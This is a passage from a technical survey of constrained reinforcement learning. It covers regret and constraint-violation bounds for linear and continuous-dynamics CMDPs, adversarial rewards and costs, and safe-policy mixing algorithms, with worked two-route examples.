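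$$b_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda_h=I+\sum_{j<k}\phi(s_h^j,a_h^j)\,\phi(s_h^j,a_h^j)^{\top},$$

where $(s_h^j,a_h^j)$ is the pair visited at step $h$ of episode $j$. In the finite case the matrix is diagonal and the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{1+n_h(s,a)}$, almost the same as before. With two features and 99 visits to pairs with features $(1,0)$, the bonus is $0.1\beta$ for any pair with those features, even in a state the agent has never seen. For a pair with features $(0,1)$ it is still $\beta$, and for $(0.6,0.8)$ it is about $0.8\beta$.

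Choosing $\beta$ is the difficult part because the agent fits the value function $V$ for step $h+1$ using the same data that it then uses to predict $V(s')$, so the proof cannot treat $V$ as fixed in advance. With finitely many states, the estimated transition probabilities are accurate for all bounded functions at once. In a linear CMDP, the proof instead controls the error for every member of a finite set of functions, chosen so that each possible value function is close to some member. $\beta$ grows with the square root of the logarithm of the covering number, which is the size of this set.

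Without constraints, the covering number stays manageable because the planned value of a state is the maximum of its action values $Q(s,a)$. Changing every $Q(s,a)$ by at most $\varepsilon$ changes their maximum by at most $\varepsilon$, so it is enough to cover the action values, which depend on about $d^2$ parameters.

In a CMDP the agent maximises reward minus the multiplier times cost, but it also needs the value of the reward and cost separately, and these can jump. In the two-route example, a greedy agent's expected cost drops from 0.2 to 0 as the multiplier passes 5, although the weighted sum hardly changes. A softmax policy smooths out the jump by choosing actions with probabilities

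$$\pi_h(a\mid s)\propto\exp\!\big(\alpha\,[Q_{r,h}(s,a)-\lambda Q_{c,h}(s,a)]\big).$$

At $\alpha=100$, lowering the multiplier from 5 to 4.999 raises the probability of going fast only from 0.5 to 0.505. The policy loses at most $(\ln A)/\alpha$ of the weighted sum at each step, so the loss is small when $\alpha$ is large.

Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff published optimistic primal-dual algorithms with softmax policies for linear CMDPs in 2022 and 2024. In each episode, the agent fits optimistic estimates of reward and cost backwards from the last step, forms the softmax policy at the current multiplier and then updates the multiplier. The 2024 algorithm, like CPD-PO, has positive violation of order $\sqrt K$.

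Small changes to the policy can undo the benefit of softmax. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, mix in a uniformly random policy to keep the multiplier small. The mixture is no longer a softmax policy, and after $n$ mixing steps their bound on the logarithm of the covering number is of order $n^2d^2$. Mixing in every episode would make the bonus grow in proportion to $K$ and the regret bound useless, so they mix only at long intervals.

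State augmentation has a similar problem. The value at one running total $z$ depends on the regression coefficients for every total the agent can reach in one step. A finer grid reduces rounding errors but increases the number of coefficients to cover. For a linear CMDP, the best grid spacing is of order $T^{-1/3}$, which gives regret and violation of order $T^{2/3}$, no better than the clipped primal-dual method.

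The zero-violation algorithm in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, by Toshinori Kitamura and colleagues, works in linear CMDPs and needs a known safe policy. The agent has to play this policy only a logarithmic number of times because its uncertainty lies along only $d$ feature directions, even with infinitely many states. Each time it plays the safe policy, it learns about the directions that matter for certifying that policy.

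A simulator removes the need to explore altogether. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, query it only at about $d$ state-action pairs, chosen so that their features cover all directions. With discount factor $\gamma$, they need

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\Big)\quad\text{or}\quad\tilde O\Big(\frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\Big)$$

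samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, under relaxed and strict feasibility respectively. Neither bound depends on the number of states. Forbidding any excess adds a factor of $1/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2)$, the same as in finite problems.

### Optimism with continuous dynamics

Physical systems often have continuous states, such as position and speed, and the next state is a nonlinear function of the current state and action plus noise:

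$$s_{h+1}=f(s_h,a_h)+\omega_h .$$

The agent doesn't know $f$, but it can fit a model to its data that predicts the next state as $\mu(s,a)$ with uncertainty $\sigma(s,a)$ for each coordinate. The proofs assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that with high probability $f$ is always within $\beta\sigma$ of $\mu$. The confidence set contains all functions within this band. The true $f$ is among them, so the basic optimistic argument still holds. But the planner has to search over infinitely many functions, which no extended linear program can do.

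Sebastian Curi, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause found a way around this in 2020 for problems without constraints. They give the planner an auxiliary control input $\eta$, with each coordinate between −1 and 1, and write

$$\tilde f(s,a)=\mu(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,\eta(s,a).$$

If the model predicts that a car will be at 10 metres, give or take 0.5, then $\eta=1$ puts it at 10.5 metres and $\eta=-1$ at 9.5. Every function in the band corresponds to some choice of $\eta$. The planner can therefore treat $\eta$ as another action and solve an ordinary control problem with the known functions $\mu$ and $\sigma$. In the real system, the agent uses only the real actions. OptCMDP makes the same kind of choice when it plans with the lowest plausible hazard probability.

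The proof also has to bound the gap between planned and actual performance differently, by tracking the distance between the planned and actual states. This distance can grow at every step. If it doubles each time, an error of one millimetre exceeds 500 metres after 19 steps.

### An adversary in the dynamics

RHC-UCRL, an algorithm by Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, adds constraints and an adversary whose action $\bar a_h$ also affects the next state, so that $s_{h+1}=f(s_h,a_h,\bar a_h)+\omega_h$. They give the example of a car merging into a busy lane, where other drivers may react by blocking it. The agent wants the policy $\pi$ with the highest reward against the worst adversary policy $\bar\pi$, among those whose cost stays within the limit against every adversary:

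$$\max_\pi\min_{\bar\pi}V_r^{\pi,\bar\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{\bar\pi}V_c^{\pi,\bar\pi}\le\tau .$$

Lagrangian methods don't work here because the adversary that lowers the reward most may not be the one that raises the cost most. Suppose another driver can either delay the car, which loses 1 unit of reward, or force it to swerve, which adds 1 unit of cost. At a multiplier of 0.5, an adversary that minimises the weighted sum always delays the car, so the agent never observes that the cost could be 1.

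Ganguly and colleagues use a large fixed penalty $\lambda$ on the excess instead:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\bar\pi}\Big(V_r^{\pi,\bar\pi}-\lambda\big[V_c^{\pi,\bar\pi}-\tau\big]_+\Big).$$

A policy that is safe against every adversary incurs no penalty, so its score is its worst-case reward. In each episode, RHC-UCRL picks the agent's policy using favourable choices of $\eta$, then picks an adversary policy against it using unfavourable ones. It runs both policies and learns from the result. The algorithm must therefore control the adversary during training, which is possible in a simulator but not among real drivers.

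Over $K$ episodes, the stated bounds are

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)\le O\Big((L_r+\lambda L_c)\,\beta_K^H M^H H^{3/2}\sqrt{K\Gamma_K}\Big),$$

$$\mathrm{Viol}_+(K)\le O\Big(L_c\,\beta_K^H M^H(1+\alpha)H^{3/2}\sqrt{K\Gamma_K}\Big).$$

Regret compares worst-case rewards. $L_r$ and $L_c$ limit how quickly reward and cost change with the state and actions, and $\beta_K$ is the width of the confidence band in units of $\sigma$. $\Gamma_K$ measures how hard $f$ is to learn, by adding up the squared uncertainties that the agent could meet in $K$ episodes. For a linear $f$, it grows only logarithmically. The factor

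$$M=(1+L_f+2L_\sigma)\sqrt{1+L_\pi^2+L_{\bar\pi}^2}$$

describes how quickly errors can grow from step to step, where the $L$ terms limit how sharply the dynamics, the uncertainty and the two policies change. If all of these are 1 and episodes have 20 steps, $M^H$ is about $6.5\times10^{16}$. The unconstrained method has the same exponential dependence on $H$.

The bounds are weaker than their square roots suggest. The theorem sets $\lambda=K^{\kappa}$ with $\kappa$ between 0 and ½, so the regret bound grows at least as fast as $K^{1/2+\kappa}$. The quantity $\alpha$ also includes a term that grows with $K$. The penalty lets the agent plan for an excess of order $H/\lambda$ in every episode, which adds up to order $HK^{1-\kappa}$. The best balance is $\kappa=\tfrac14$, which makes both bounds of order $K^{3/4}$, apart from the factors $\beta_K^H$ and $\sqrt{\Gamma_K}$. Their product must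 then grow more slowly than $K^{1/4}$ for the bounds to be sublinear, which is stricter than the published condition.

Safe episodes don't offset unsafe ones in the violation bound, but the bound counts only the excess cost caused by the adversary the algorithm chose. A different adversary might cause more. The regret proof bounds the penalised score of the agent's policy against every adversary, so its argument seems strong enough to cover other adversaries too, but the theorem does not include them.

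The theorem also assumes that the agent solves both planning problems exactly in every episode. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that these problems are hard to solve directly. In their experiments, they represent the two policies and $\eta$ with neural networks, update them with gradient steps, and replace the episodic problem with a discounted one. The guarantee does not cover any of these approximations.

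They tested RHC-UCRL on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a pendulum upright, with an adversary disturbing the motion. It stayed within the cost limit in both, and on the cart it approached the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes. They compared it only with the unconstrained version of the algorithm, which exceeded the limit on the cart from about episode 1,000 and on the pendulum throughout the evaluation. Since that version ignores cost, the comparison shows that the penalty works but not whether optimism helped.

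## Rewards and constraints that change over time

The optimistic algorithms use averages of past rewards and costs to predict future ones, which works only if the means stay the same across episodes. To cover every possible pattern of change, researchers let an adversary choose the values. If only the rewards change, an agent can still keep both regret and violation at order $\sqrt K$. If the costs change too, no algorithm can do this against the best policy in hindsight, so the positive results use weaker benchmarks. In a different problem, the agent doesn't know the limit $\tau$ and has to estimate it. In all these settings, the transition probabilities are unknown but fixed.

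### Changing rewards and fixed average costs

Let $r^k$ be the reward function that the adversary chooses for episode $k$. The regret compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole run, among those whose expected cost is within the limit:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\max_{\pi:\,V_c^{\pi}\le\tau}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_{r^k}^{\pi}-V_{r^k}^{\pi_k}\big).$$

Planning with average rewards, as OptCMDP does, can fail completely when rewards change over time. Suppose two routes have no hazard, and on each trip one earns 1 and the other earns nothing. If the agent chooses deterministically, an adversary that knows the algorithm can predict each choice and put the reward on the other route. Over $K$ trips, the agent then earns nothing, while always taking one of the two routes would have earned at least $K/2$.

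The usual remedy is to change the policy gradually. Stradi and colleagues do this in SV-OPS, which they introduced in the same paper as CV-OPS. SV-OPS works with losses, $\ell=1-r$, and keeps an extended occupancy measure $z$ like the one in OptCMDP's linear program. After each episode it estimates the loss of every state-action pair as

$$\hat\ell_h(s,a)=\frac{\ell_h(s,a)}{u_h(s,a)+\gamma}\ \text{ if the agent visited the pair, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

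Here $u_h(s,a)$ is the highest probability of visiting the pair $(s,a)$ under any plausible transition model, and $\gamma$ is a small constant. Dividing by the probability makes up for the episodes in which the agent doesn't observe the loss at that pair. If the agent visits a pair in one episode out of ten and the loss there is 0.5, the estimate is about 5 in those episodes and 0 in the rest, so it averages about 0.5. Because $u$ is an upper bound, the estimates are slightly too low on average, which is a form of optimism. The constant $\gamma$ keeps them from becoming very large at pairs the agent rarely visits.

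SV-OPS then multiplies each $z_h(s,a,s')$ by $e^{-\eta\hat\ell_h(s,a)}$, with a small step size $\eta$, and projects the result onto an optimistically safe set. This set contains every occupancy measure that satisfies the limit in some plausible transition model when costs are at the low ends of their intervals. The projection picks the member of the set closest in relative entropy.

As long as the intervals hold, the set contains every policy that is truly safe, including the best one in hindsight. The standard analysis of gradual updates bounds the regret against any policy that stays in the set throughout, so it covers that one too. The bound on violation follows from the shrinking intervals, as it does for OptCMDP. In a process where the agent may be in any of the $S$ states at each step,

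$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{Viol}_+(K)\ \le\ \tilde O\big(H^2S\sqrt{AK}\big).$$

This is the same order as the leading term for OptCMDP, so changing rewards don't make the problem noticeably harder. SV-OPS doesn't need a Slater gap either, but it has to solve a convex program in each episode.

### Mixing in a safe policy

SV-OPS breaks the limit while it learns, for the same reason as OptCMDP. S-OPS avoids this if the agent knows a safe policy $\bar\pi$ with cost $c_0$ and gap $\zeta$. It first finds the policy that SV-OPS would play and computes an upper bound $w$ on its cost, using the high ends of the cost intervals and the highest plausible probability of visiting each pair. If $w$ is above $\tau$, S-OPS plays $\bar\pi$ with probability

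$$\lambda=\frac{w-\tau}{w-c_0}$$

and otherwise plays the SV-OPS policy. It makes this draw once, before the episode starts. The expected cost is at most $\lambda c_0+(1-\lambda)w$, which equals $\tau$.

In the two-route example, if the fast route keeps earning 1 and SV-OPS has settled on the best policy in its set, that policy always goes fast when the hazard interval is $0.2\pm0.1$. Its worst plausible cost $w$ is 0.3, so S-OPS plays "always slow" with probability $\lambda=\tfrac23$ and goes fast one third of the time. When the interval is $0.2\pm0.05$, the SV-OPS policy goes fast two thirds of the time. Then $w$ is 0.167 and $\lambda$ is 0.4, so S-OPS goes fast 40 per cent of the time. A planner that assumed the worst plausible hazard would go fast with the same probabilities as S-OPS.

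Unlike OptPess-LP and DOPE, S-OPS never has to play only the safe policy. Because $w$ is at most $H$, it always plays the uncertain policy with probability at least $\zeta/H$.

In October 2026, Qian Zuo and Francesco Emanuele Stradi improved the original regret bound for S-OPS, of order $H^4S\sqrt{AK}/\min\{\zeta,\zeta^2\}$, in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, without changing the algorithm. Rearranging the formula for $\lambda$ gives

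$$\lambda\,\zeta=(1-\lambda)(w-\tau).$$

Playing the safe policy loses at most $\lambda H$ of reward per episode, which is therefore at most $\frac{H}{\zeta}(1-\lambda)(w-\tau)$. The factor $1-\lambda$ is the probability that the agent plays the uncertain policy and collects data about it, so the product falls as the data come in. The older proof dropped this factor and then paid an extra $H/\zeta$ to relate the errors to the data. The new bound is

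$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)\le\tilde O\Big(\frac{H^3S\sqrt{AK}}{\zeta}+\frac{H^4S^3A}{\zeta}\Big).$$

With 20 steps and a gap of 0.1, the leading term is 200 times smaller than before. The result also shows that the factor $1/\zeta^2$ is unnecessary even when rewards change. CV-OPS passes its safe policy to S-OPS, so it should benefit in the same way.

### Finding a safer policy safely

The safe policy that the agent knows may be close to the limit even if much safer ones exist. For example, if the two-route agent knows only that it may go fast 45 per cent of the time, that policy has a gap of 0.01, whereas "always slow" has a gap of 0.1. The lower bound of order $\sqrt K/\zeta$ that Stradi and colleagues proved depends on the largest gap of any policy, $\zeta_{\max}$, so it did not rule out an algorithm that replaces a poor safe policy with a better one.

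Zuo and Stradi propose such an algorithm, MA-OPS. It searches for the policy with the largest gap under optimistic estimates, then computes a pessimistic estimate of that policy's gap. During the search, it mixes the candidate with the known safe policy using the S-OPS rule, so no episode breaks the limit. The search stops when the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one. Since the optimistic estimate is at least $\zeta_{\max}$, the new policy has a gap of at least $\zeta_{\max}/2$. If the original policy already passes a similar test, the agent keeps it. S-OPS then runs with the chosen policy for the remaining episodes.

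The search takes at most order $H^4S^2A/(\zeta\zeta_{\max})$ episodes. For 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps, $\zeta=0.1$ and $\zeta_{\max}=1$, this is 160 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. The total regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)\le\tilde O\Big(\frac{H^3S\sqrt{AK}}{\zeta_{\max}}+\frac{H^5S^3A}{\zeta\,\zeta_{\max}}\Big).$$

The original policy's gap now appears only in the term that does not grow with $K$. The bound also covers fixed rewards, where its leading term is smaller than that of DOPE+ when $\zeta_{\max}$ exceeds $\sqrt H\,\zeta$. Running DOPE+ after the search should combine the two improvements, though nobody seems to have proved this.

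Zuo and Stradi show that no algorithm with zero violation can avoid regret of order $\sqrt K/\zeta_{\max}+1/(\zeta\zeta_{\max})$. The second term comes from a process with one state and three actions. One action is the known safe policy, which earns little. The other two earn more, but one is unsafe and the agent doesn't know which. To be safe either way, it can try them only about a fraction $\zeta/\zeta_{\max}$ of the time. Each try gives information of order $\zeta_{\max}^2$, so the average information per episode is only of order $\zeta\zeta_{\max}$. The agent therefore needs on the order of $1/(\zeta\zeta_{\max})$ episodes to tell the two actions apart, and it loses a constant amount of reward in each episode.

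### Why changing costs are harder

When costs have fixed means, what the agent learns early in the run helps it later. An adversary can make early costs misleading.

Suppose that an agent makes 10,000 trips and its average cost may be at most 0.5. On each of the first 5,000 trips, the fast route earns 1 and costs 1, and the slow route earns and costs nothing. No route earns anything after that, but the later costs have two versions:

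- In the mild version, the later trips cost nothing. "Always fast" then has an average cost of exactly 0.5 over the whole run and earns 5,000.
- In the harsh version, every later trip costs 0.5, whichever route the agent takes. There is then no way to make up for earlier excesses.

The agent can't tell the versions apart until half the trips are over. If it always goes fast in the first half, it matches the best policy in the mild version but ends up 2,500 over the limit in the harsh one. If it goes fast only half the time, it stays within the limit in both but earns 2,500 less than the best policy in the mild version. Any choice in between gives regret or violation proportional to the number of trips, even if trips under the limit are allowed to offset trips over it.

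Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) showed in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that in general no algorithm can attain the reward-in-hindsight, which is the highest reward the agent could have earned within the constraints if it had known the adversary's choices in advance. Their setting has no states that the agent moves between, so unknown transitions do not cause the difficulty.

They also found that an agent can attain a weaker benchmark, the lower convex hull of the reward-in-hindsight as a function of how often each kind of trip occurs. In the mild version, half the trips pay and half are free, and the reward-in-hindsight is 0.5 per trip. It would also be 0.5 if all the trips paid, because the agent could go fast only half the time, and it would be 0 if all were free. *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (2013) notes that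 the reward-in-hindsight need not be convex, and it is not convex here because the mixed run's 0.5 exceeds 0.25, the average of the other two values. The lower convex hull gives 0.25 for the mixed run. Mannor and colleagues give an explicit strategy based on calibrated forecasts of the adversary's choices.

With a single constraint, they proved that this is the best attainable benchmark among continuous functions. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) removes the continuity requirement, at least when the frequencies are rational.

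Another response is to assume the costs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, as *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints* (2017) does. This returns to the setting of SV-OPS. Results for costs without a fixed distribution have to compare the learner with a weaker benchmark.

### Comparing with a policy that is safe in every episode

The "always fast" policy causes trouble in the example because it breaks the limit on every early trip and meets it only on average. Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019), in *Cautious regret minimization*, exclude such policies by requiring the comparison policy to meet its budget over shorter windows of time. The strictest choice is a window of one episode, which requires $V_{c^k}^{\pi}\le\tau$ for every $k$, where $c^k$ is the cost function of episode $k$. In the example, a policy that meets this requirement can go fast at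 most half the time on paying trips, so it earns 2,500 in both versions. An agent that goes fast half the time earns the same and stays within the limit.

*Optimal Regret and Hard Violation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Roy and Das, 2026) gives an algorithm for finite CMDPs with changing rewards and costs. Its regret and positive violation are of order $\sqrt K$, although the agent doesn't know the transitions and sees only the rewards and costs of the state-action pairs it visits. The algorithm needs no Slater gap or known safe policy, and it performs only one Euclidean projection per episode. It adapts a method by Abhishek Sinha and Rahul Vaze for convex optimisation, which is compared with a decision that is safe in every round. The guarantees therefore don't contradict the impossibility result, which concerns policies that are safe only on average.

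*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) uses the same comparison for linear CMDPs with $d$ features. The earlier algorithm by Yu, Bae and Lee occasionally mixes in a uniformly random policy, and its regret and violation are of order $K^{3/4}$ with changing rewards and fixed average costs. The mixing slows the rate but is needed because the proof bounds the multiplier with a divergence that can be infinite if the current policy rules out any action.

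The new algorithm avoids mixing by making the multiplier grow exponentially. It keeps a running total of estimated excess cost, $Z_k$, and sets

$$Z_{k+1}=Z_k+\hat V_c^k-\tau-R_k,\qquad \lambda_k=\kappa\, e^{\kappa Z_k},$$

where $\hat V_c^k$ is the estimated cost of the current policy, $\kappa$ is of order $1/(H\sqrt K)$ for large $K$, and $R_k$ is a small allowance. Weighted by the multipliers, the allowances cancel the part of the policy's learning error that grows with the multipliers. Yu and colleagues then obtain

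$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)+e^{\kappa Z_{K+1}}-1\ \le\ \tilde O(\sqrt K).$$

The regret bound follows immediately because the exponential is positive. To bound the violation, we use the fact that the agent can earn at most $H$ more per episode than the comparison policy, so the regret is at least $-HK$. The exponential is then at most of order $HK$, and $Z_{K+1}$ is at most about $\ln(HK)/\kappa$, which is of order $H\sqrt K$ up to logarithms. The allowances also add up to order $\sqrt K$. SA-CVI-UCB needed a Slater gap at this step to choose the slope of its penalty, but the exponential becomes steep enough without one.

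A modified version prevents cancellation. It adds only excesses to the running total, and sets the multiplier to zero for any episode whose estimated cost is within the limit, much as CPD-PO does. Its regret and positive violation are both at most

$$\tilde O\big(\sqrt{d^3H^4K}+\sqrt{dH^5K}+d^3H^4\big).$$

The computation doesn't depend on the number of states, but the agent must observe the complete reward and cost functions after each episode, including the values for actions it didn't take. Yu and colleagues leave to future work the harder case in which the agent observes only the rewards and costs of the states and actions it visits.

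Comparing the learner with a policy that is safe in every episode can give a very weak guarantee. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the fast route has a constraint cost of 1 on just one of 10,000 trips. The comparison policy can then take the fast route with probability at most 0.1 on every trip. If the slow route has a constraint cost of 1 on some other trip, no policy is safe in every episode, so the guarantee is vacuous.

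### A fraction of the unconstrained optimum

WC-OPS, by Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, compares the agent with a fraction of what it could earn with no constraint at all. To define the fraction, divide the limit evenly among the steps. Suppose that some policy keeps the cost of every step at least $\xi$ below its share, in every episode and at every state-action pair it may visit. The fraction is then

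$$\alpha=\frac{\xi}{1+\xi}.$$

To see where it comes from, mix this policy with any other one, giving the other a weight of $\alpha$. The other policy can exceed the limit by at most 1 per step, so the average excess per step is at most

$$\frac{\xi}{1+\xi}\cdot1-\frac{1}{1+\xi}\cdot\xi=0.$$

The mixture is thus safe in every episode, and it earns at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the other policy's reward. Taking the unconstrained optimum as the other policy gives the benchmark.

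In the mild version of the example, the slow route is always 0.5 below the limit, so $\alpha$ is one third and the benchmark is 1,667. In the harsh version, no later trip is strictly below the limit, so $\alpha$ and the benchmark are both zero. Since $\xi$ is at most 1, the agent is never guaranteed more than half the unconstrained optimum. The mixture is safe in every episode, so the best policy that is safe in every episode earns at least as much as this benchmark. An algorithm that competes with that policy, like Roy and Das's, therefore also guarantees the fraction $\alpha$.

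WC-OPS handles both fixed and changing average costs without advance knowledge of which case applies. Like SV-OPS, it searches an optimistically safe set, but after the $n$th visit to a pair it moves the cost estimate towards the new observation by a step of $(1+\Gamma)/n$. When $\Gamma=0$, the estimate is the ordinary average. $\Gamma$ becomes positive only if the total observed excess passes a threshold of order $\sqrt k$ after $k$ episodes, and recent costs then count for more. If the average costs are fixed, the excess stays below the threshold with high probability. WC-OPS then has regret of order $\sqrt K$ against the best policy that is safe on average, and positive violation of the same order, with no Slater gap. If the costs change arbitrarily, its regret against the fraction and its signed violation are of order $\sqrt K$.

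The threshold is conservative. In a problem the size of the two-route example, with $\delta=0.05$, the total excess could not reach it before about half a million episodes, even if every step incurred the maximum cost. Until then, WC-OPS would keep averaging over old costs, however misleading they were. In a synthetic experiment with fixed distributions, its regret was close to OptCMDP's and its constraint violation was much lower.

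| Algorithm | Average costs | Regret is measured against | Growth of regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-OPS | Fixed | Best policy that is safe on average | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$, positive |
| S-OPS | Fixed | Best policy that is safe on average | $\sqrt K/\zeta$ | Zero |
| MA-OPS | Fixed | Best policy that is safe on average | $\sqrt K/\zeta_{\max}$ | Zero |
| Roy and Das | Changing | Best policy that is safe in every episode | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$, positive |
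| Yu and colleagues, linear features | Changing | Best policy that is safe in every episode | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$, positive |
| WC-OPS | Changing | Fraction $\xi/(1+\xi)$ of the unconstrained optimum | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$, signed |

All six allow the rewards to change.

### Limits that the agent has to estimate

*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) considers CMDPs with unknown limits. Its examples are a self-driving car in a foreign country, which may not know the local rules, and tests of a new drug, where researchers don't know the highest safe dose. The paper assumes that the agent sees a random sample of the limit at every step, along with the reward and cost. This is a strong assumption for drug testing, because researchers don't get a noisy measurement of the highest safe dose from each patient.

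Their algorithm, SPOT, is OptPrimalDual-CMDP with an estimated limit. It averages the values observed in the most recent fraction $\omega$ of episodes and computes a confidence radius. A pessimistic version subtracts the radius from the estimated limit, and an optimistic version adds it. If the two-route agent knows that $p=0.2$ and estimates the limit as $0.1\pm0.05$, the pessimistic version aims to go fast 25 per cent of the time and the optimistic version 75 per cent. If the true limit is 0.1, the optimistic version's limit of 0.15 exceeds it by 0.05.

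For one constraint, and leaving out terms that do not grow with $K$, the regret bounds are

$$\tilde O\Big(H^2\sqrt{S\mathcal NK}+(1+\rho)H^2\sqrt{SAK/\omega}\Big)\ \text{(pessimistic)},$$

$$\tilde O\Big(H^2\sqrt{S\mathcal NK}+(1+\rho)H^2\sqrt K\Big)\ \text{(optimistic)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the same ratio as in the bounds of Efroni and colleagues, but computed for the lowered or raised limit. The first term seems to be missing the same factor of $\sqrt A$ as theirs. In both versions the signed violation is at most of order

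$$\Big(1+\frac1\rho\Big)H^2\sqrt{S\mathcal NK}+H^2\sqrt{SAK/\omega}.$$

Zuo and He say that pessimism reduces constraint violation but also reduces reward. This trade-off is plausible, but their theorems support only the loss of reward. The pessimistic version has a larger regret bound, while the violation bounds have the same form. Zuo and He also suggest blending the two limits but give no separate theorem for the blend.

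The window is meant to help when the limit drifts. With $\omega=0.5$, if the limit changes at episode 1,000, the estimate uses data from before the change until about episode 2,000. However, the proof measures the estimation error against a single fixed mean, so it covers a limit that varies randomly around that mean but not one whose mean drifts.

The pessimistic theorem also assumes that some policy is strictly within the lowered limit. This can't be true at the start, when the radius is $H$ and the lowered limit is zero or less.
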